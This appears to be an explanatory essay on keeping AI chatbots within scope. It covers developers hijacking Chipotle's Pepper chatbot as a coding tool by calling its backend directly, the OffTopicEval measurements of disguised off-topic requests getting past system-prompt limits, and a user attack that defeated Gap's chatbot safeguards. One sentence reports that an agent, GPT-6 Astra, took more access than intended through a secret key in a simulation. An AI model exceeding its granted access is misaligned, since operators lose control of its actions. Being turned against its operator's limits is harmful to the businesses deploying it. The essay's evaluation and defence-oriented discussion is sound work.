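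Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, takes orders through a chatbot called Pepper. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers noticed in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer programming questions and write Python code. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with the company's computers and built a way to send requests to them directly. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source programming tool. He published the result as "ChipotlAI Max", with instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots. Chipotle soon changed its system to prevent this.

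Accounts of Chipotle's response conflict. CX Foundation wrote on 24 March that the company had already stopped off-topic conversations, but Gizmodo describes developers still using Pepper for code some time afterwards. The first fix may have blocked off-topic requests in the chat window but not those sent to Pepper directly. Wolfe writes in *This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos*, without giving a source, that Chipotle at first dismissed the reports as "misinformation". The evidence that Pepper wrote code is still better than a screenshot, because Gizmodo interviewed Dezendorf, whose tool depended on Pepper doing so.

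A request for Python code is off-topic for a restaurant's chatbot, meaning outside its scope. The chatbot can still answer it well because the request isn't off-distribution for the underlying model, whose training data probably included a great deal of code.

### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic also sold a product meant for a narrow purpose, but it welcomed people who used it for other things. The product, Claude Code, lets Claude write and run programs on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says the company expected developers to use it for coding, which they did, but they soon used it for "almost everything else" too. According to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), people who had never opened a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands) used Claude Code to organise folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas.

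Claude Code could do this because so much work on a computer can be done by running commands. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, calls it a general agent "disguised as a developer tool". Fortune (2026) reports that some non-developers disliked both the name and the programmer's interface. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which offers many of the same abilities in an ordinary chat window.

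In May 2026 Anthropic sorted 1.2 million Cowork sessions by type of work. Business operations, such as combining scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4%, and content, such as drafts and slide decks, made up 16.4%. Software development was only 8.7%. The business operations share is large partly because Anthropic used no separate categories for marketing, finance or human resources. About 5% of sessions were personal, and some of those were companionship-style conversations, even though Anthropic presents Cowork as a tool for work.

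These figures show what people did after Anthropic had built a product for non-programmers. Neither they nor Anthropic's announcement gives the share of Claude Code's earlier use that was for something other than programming.

### Telling the model what to refuse

The easiest way to set a scope is to state it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An operator might, for example, tell the model to answer only questions about parcels. The model then answers or declines each request. No separate program enforces the instruction, so it fails whenever the model misjudges a request or follows the user's message instead of the operator's instruction.

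Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how often this happens. They wrote system prompts for 21 narrow assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do, with rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply for off-topic requests and some examples. The off-topic test was 3,351 exam questions on factual subjects. A language model also rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping the same answer. For the appointment scheduler, a question about probability might become one about patients missing appointments.

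The researchers also gave each assistant 50 questions that it should answer. Some of their results in English were:

| | Answered in-scope questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
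| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models did this well, but operators often choose small, cheap models for customer service, and those were much less reliable. The strangest result was that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the disguised questions but answered nearly all the plain ones. The rewriting may have made the disguised questions look more like the manipulation its instructions warned about.

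One failure also made others more likely. After Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, answered a single disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. An operator that tests only the first message of a conversation would miss this.

Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each user message, telling the model either to disregard the text above and concentrate on the system prompt or to reduce the request to its simplest form before responding. The reminder to disregard the text above raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected its answers to in-scope questions. But it cut the share of in-scope questions that Gemma 3 27B answered from 74% to 37%, and the share that Mistral 24B answered in Hindi from 67% to 19%. An operator would have to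 test the reminder on its own model and in every language its customers use.

These tests are harder than real use in one way and easier in another. Few customers would bring a university exam question to a bank's chatbot, and disguising one takes more effort than most would make. But ChatGPT wrote the in-scope questions, and the researchers kept only those that three people agreed were in scope. Real customers also ask unclear and borderline questions, so a model would probably refuse more of their in-scope questions by mistake. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table.

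### Other ways to limit scope

A developer can train the limits into the model. The developer collects example requests, each paired with the desired response, such as an answer to a question about fines or a polite refusal to write an essay, and adjusts the model's parameters until the model responds that way. The model then tends to stay within scope even without a reminder. But the examples cover only requests that somebody thought of, and the model usually keeps its other abilities, as AI Dungeon's players found. The developer also has to train the model again to change the scope later.

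Lei and colleagues tried activation steering, which adds a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to push it towards its instructions, without changing its parameters. They found those numbers by comparing the model's internal state under the normal system prompt with its state under a reversed one, which told it to refuse in-scope requests and accept off-topic ones. For an appointment scheduler running on Ministral 8B, steering raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 0% to 39%, but lowered the answer rate for in-scope questions from 77% to 65%.

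Another option is to put a filter in front of the model. A classifier reads each request and either passes it on or blocks it, in which case the user gets a standard reply. A blocked request never reaches the main model, so the user can't talk the model into answering it. The filter can still make mistakes or be set up incorrectly. The Information reported that in December 2025 a user got the chatbot of Gap, a clothing company, to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the chatbot, said the same person had attacked more than a dozen of its clients' chatbots. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its detection system had stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, where the safeguards were misconfigured.

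A filter can also block the customers it is supposed to let through. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that a bank's chatbot objected to part of the bank's own name. A list of forbidden words would produce this mistake, though the cause may have been something else. Filters that check one message at a time also have trouble with short replies such as "And for two of them?", which could be about library fines or vodka, depending on the earlier messages.

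Operators can also restrict the tools and data a model can use. The operator supplies a list of permitted functions, such as looking up an order, and the surrounding software refuses any other action. Cowork works partly like this, since Claude can read or change only the folders and outside services that a user has allowed. Anthropic warns that Claude could still delete files within an allowed folder if it misreads an instruction. An agent may also find a way to get more access than anyone intended, as GPT-6 Astra did with the secret key in OpenAI's simulation.

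Restricting a model's tools limits what it can do but not what it can write. A car dealer's chatbot that cannot sell cars can still promise one for a dollar. Restricting the data is also incomplete, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training. An operator that makes its chatbot answer only from approved documents still depends on the quality of those documents. CX Foundation describes a bank whose contact centre had 15,000 of them, so many that it took 50 of its best staff off their usual work for three months to review and rewrite the answers.

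Finally, an operator can limit the interface. If customers choose from buttons marked "track a parcel" and "change delivery date", the software receives only those two requests. The assistant then works like a telephone menu, and a customer whose parcel arrived broken has no way to report it. Weaker limits, such as Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing conversations, keep the text box but also interrupt ordinary users. Interface limits also affect only people who use the interface. Soltan bypassed Pepper's chat window, so Chipotle needed checks on its own computers as well.

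Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted by CX Foundation, recommends that companies enforce scope in the product and not only in the prompt. The cases support this, especially for actions. A program can reliably block a refund above $50 because it only has to check a number. Limits on subject matter, such as answering only questions about parcels, are harder to check reliably and will always depend on the judgement of a person or a model.

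### When off-topic requests are rare

Most customers of a narrow product ask about the product, which changes what a good refusal rate looks like. Suppose the library's assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 2% are off-topic, and makes mistakes at the rates that Lei and colleagues measured for GPT-5 with undisguised questions:

wrongly refused: 98,000 × 0.95% = 931

wrongly accepted: 2,000 × 1.62% = 32

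The assistant wrongly refuses 29 on-topic requests for every off-topic request it answers. It also correctly refuses 1,968 off-topic requests, so about a third of its refusals are mistakes. If only 0.5% of requests were off-topic, about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, even though the model would be just as accurate.

Now suppose the library adds the reminder to concentrate on the system prompt. In Lei and colleagues' test, this raised GPT-5's wrong refusals to 1.81% and lowered its wrong acceptances to 0.67%. The library would wrongly refuse 1,774 visitors instead of 931 and wrongly answer 13 off-topic requests instead of 32:

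(1,774 − 931) ÷ (32 − 13) = 44

For each off-topic answer it prevented, the reminder would wrongly refuse 44 visitors. That is too many if the off-topic answers are limericks, but might be acceptable if they are advice on drug doses. If all 2,000 off-topic requests were disguised, the reminder would prevent about 200 off-topic answers, with only about four wrong refusals for each. So the library needs to know how many of its visitors are trying to get round the limits.

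OffTopicEval's overall score gives a different verdict. It is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low, of the share of in-scope questions answered and the share of off-topic questions refused:

score = 2 × answered × refused ÷ (answered + refused)

The reminder raised GPT-5's score from 89.0 to 91.9, because the formula counts the two shares equally no matter how rare off-topic requests are. The formula also averages the results for plain and disguised questions, and most of the improvement came from the disguised ones.

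The rise in wrong refusals is uncertain. The 21 assistants had 1,050 in-scope questions in English between them, so the rise from 0.95% to 1.81% represents only nine more refused questions, from 10 to 19. A library with mostly honest visitors would need many more in-scope questions to measure this rate reliably, and would do better to take them from its own logs.

### Requests the operator did not mention

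An operator's instructions never cover everything, so the companies that build the models must also decide what a model should do in the cases those instructions leave out. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its rules in Claude's constitution. Under both, an operator can narrow what users can ask for, and the model should generally help when the operator has set no limit.

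The first public version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, includes an example close to the Chipotle case. An operator has told the assistant to help customers with billing, and a customer asks for a sorting program in Python. Under this version, the assistant should write the program because the operator never told it to refuse other requests. The 2025 versions still ranked an operator's instructions above a user's, so an operator that wanted refusals could ask for them.

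The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on what the operator would probably want. If the operator's instructions don't cover a request, Claude should generally help within the spirit of those instructions. For example, if a user asks a software product's customer service assistant a general coding question, Claude can usually help, because the operator would probably be happy with that. The constitution also has Claude tell users what it can't help with, regardless of the operator's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

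Under OpenAI's example, a restaurant's assistant that is told to take burrito orders and given no other limits should write the Python code. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would have to guess whether the restaurant would mind, and could reasonably write the code or decline. An operator that wants a narrow product therefore has to say so with either company's models. Lei and colleagues did set such limits in their system prompts, so helpful defaults can't excuse the failures they found.

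People also disagree about what falls within a model's scope. Amazon describes its shopping assistant, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, as a tool for making shopping faster and easier. In March 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reported that Rufus had answered a complex question about modelling robot sensors. In the site's own test, Rufus explained how x86 and ARM processors differ but resisted most other attempts to get off-topic answers. One reader pointed out that comparing two types of product is what a shopping assistant is for.

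The same assistant could also decline a question clearly about shopping. According to PPC Land, a July 2026 report by the Center for Law and the Economy found that the assistant replied that it lacked information when researchers asked for boots or fishing reels "made in the USA", but produced a list when they changed the wording to "in the USA". If that was a limit on scope, it depended on the wording rather than on what the customer wanted.

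### Intended use in law

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents count as evidence of what the provider intends. Use outside that purpose is reasonably foreseeable misuse if it may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

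"Misuse" here doesn't require bad intentions. Suppose a company sells a system for sorting job applications by language, and a recruiter starts treating its confidence scores as a ranking of the candidates. Systems that screen job applicants are generally high-risk under the Act, and the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. Most shop chatbots are not high-risk, so this duty would not have applied to Pepper. But a business takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as an employer might by setting up a general assistant to rank applicants.

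In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Federal regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer that an assistant is "not for medical use" would therefore have little effect if the company also advertised it for interpreting blood tests.

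Usage logs matter to both systems, but in different ways. In Europe, once logs show a misuse that nobody had thought of, the provider may no longer be able to plausibly call it unforeseeable. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform after sale and to use it in assessing risks. Even a use that makes up a tiny share of requests can become foreseeable, because a provider that has seen it every day for months knows it will happen again.

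In the United States, a company's knowledge of how people use its product is weaker evidence that it intends that use. Under the FDA's regulation since 2021, a company isn't considered to intend an unapproved use of an approved or cleared device solely because it knows that healthcare providers use the device that way. That protection doesn't directly cover a general assistant that the FDA has never reviewed and that patients consult at home. Still, OpenAI's knowledge that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare would be weaker evidence of intent than an advertisement inviting people to send in their symptoms.

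If knowing how customers use a product creates duties, a company has a reason not to look at its logs. Europe's monitoring requirement partly addresses this for high-risk systems. For other products, what counts as "reasonably foreseeable" depends on what a sensible provider would have expected, so ignorance shouldn't be much of a defence when similar products' failures have been in the news. After the Chevrolet, DPD and Chipotle cases, a company would struggle to argue that it didn't expect customers to ask its chatbot for a poem or a program.

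Companies can also widen a product's intended purpose through what they say about it. Anthropic encouraged Cowork's users "to try things you don’t expect to work". This is a sensible way to learn about a new product, but the encouragement would make it harder to argue later that a surprising use fell outside the intended purpose.

The same idea appears in contracts. Chipotle's terms of use allow people to modify its services only as reasonably necessary to use them for their "intended purpose". A law professor told Gizmodo that turning Pepper into a programming tool was clearly outside that purpose, but the company would struggle to prove damages.

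### Narrow scope or new uses

The main argument for a narrow scope is that an operator can vouch only for what it has tested. Glean sells AI search software to businesses. When a reporter for The Information asked its chatbot how much vodka to buy for a party of 20, it suggested two or three bottles. It then answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got injured. The vodka answer is harmless, but Glean had no obvious reason to test its chatbot on medical or legal questions.

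An operator may also be held responsible for what its chatbot writes. According to the University of Sydney (2026), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer named Moffatt about a policy that did not exist, and the airline refused to honour it, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. A narrower scope would not have prevented the mistake, because the answer was about the airline's own business. Narrowing the scope reduces the number of subjects on which a chatbot can mislead people, but the most expensive mistakes may be about the company's own prices and policies.

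Cost is not a strong argument for restricting a model's scope. Operators generally pay for every answer, and CX Foundation says Chipotle risked wasting a lot of money, but the law professor who spoke to Gizmodo thought the coding requests had no meaningful effect on Chipotle's costs. A limit on how much each visitor can use would control the expense without anyone having to decide which questions are on topic.

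The best argument for a wide scope is that Anthropic built Cowork after learning what non-programmers wanted from Claude Code, which it could not have learned if Claude Code had refused everything except code. But this success story comes from the company that sells the product, and Anthropic has not published a comparable list of unexpected uses that went badly. Anthropic also earns money when people find new uses for Claude, whereas Chipotle gains nothing when someone uses Pepper to write Python. Fullpath also learned from unexpected uses of its product, but it planned to respond by tightening its limits.

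Most operators are closer to Chipotle's position, but they can learn from off-topic requests without answering them all. The library could let its assistant answer harmless questions on any subject, limit its access to the catalogue and the fines system, and have it refuse legal and medical questions while referring users to someone who can help. The library could then count the refusals by subject each month. If requests about letters from landlords kept recurring, it could test the assistant on them before deciding whether to add tenancy questions to its scope.
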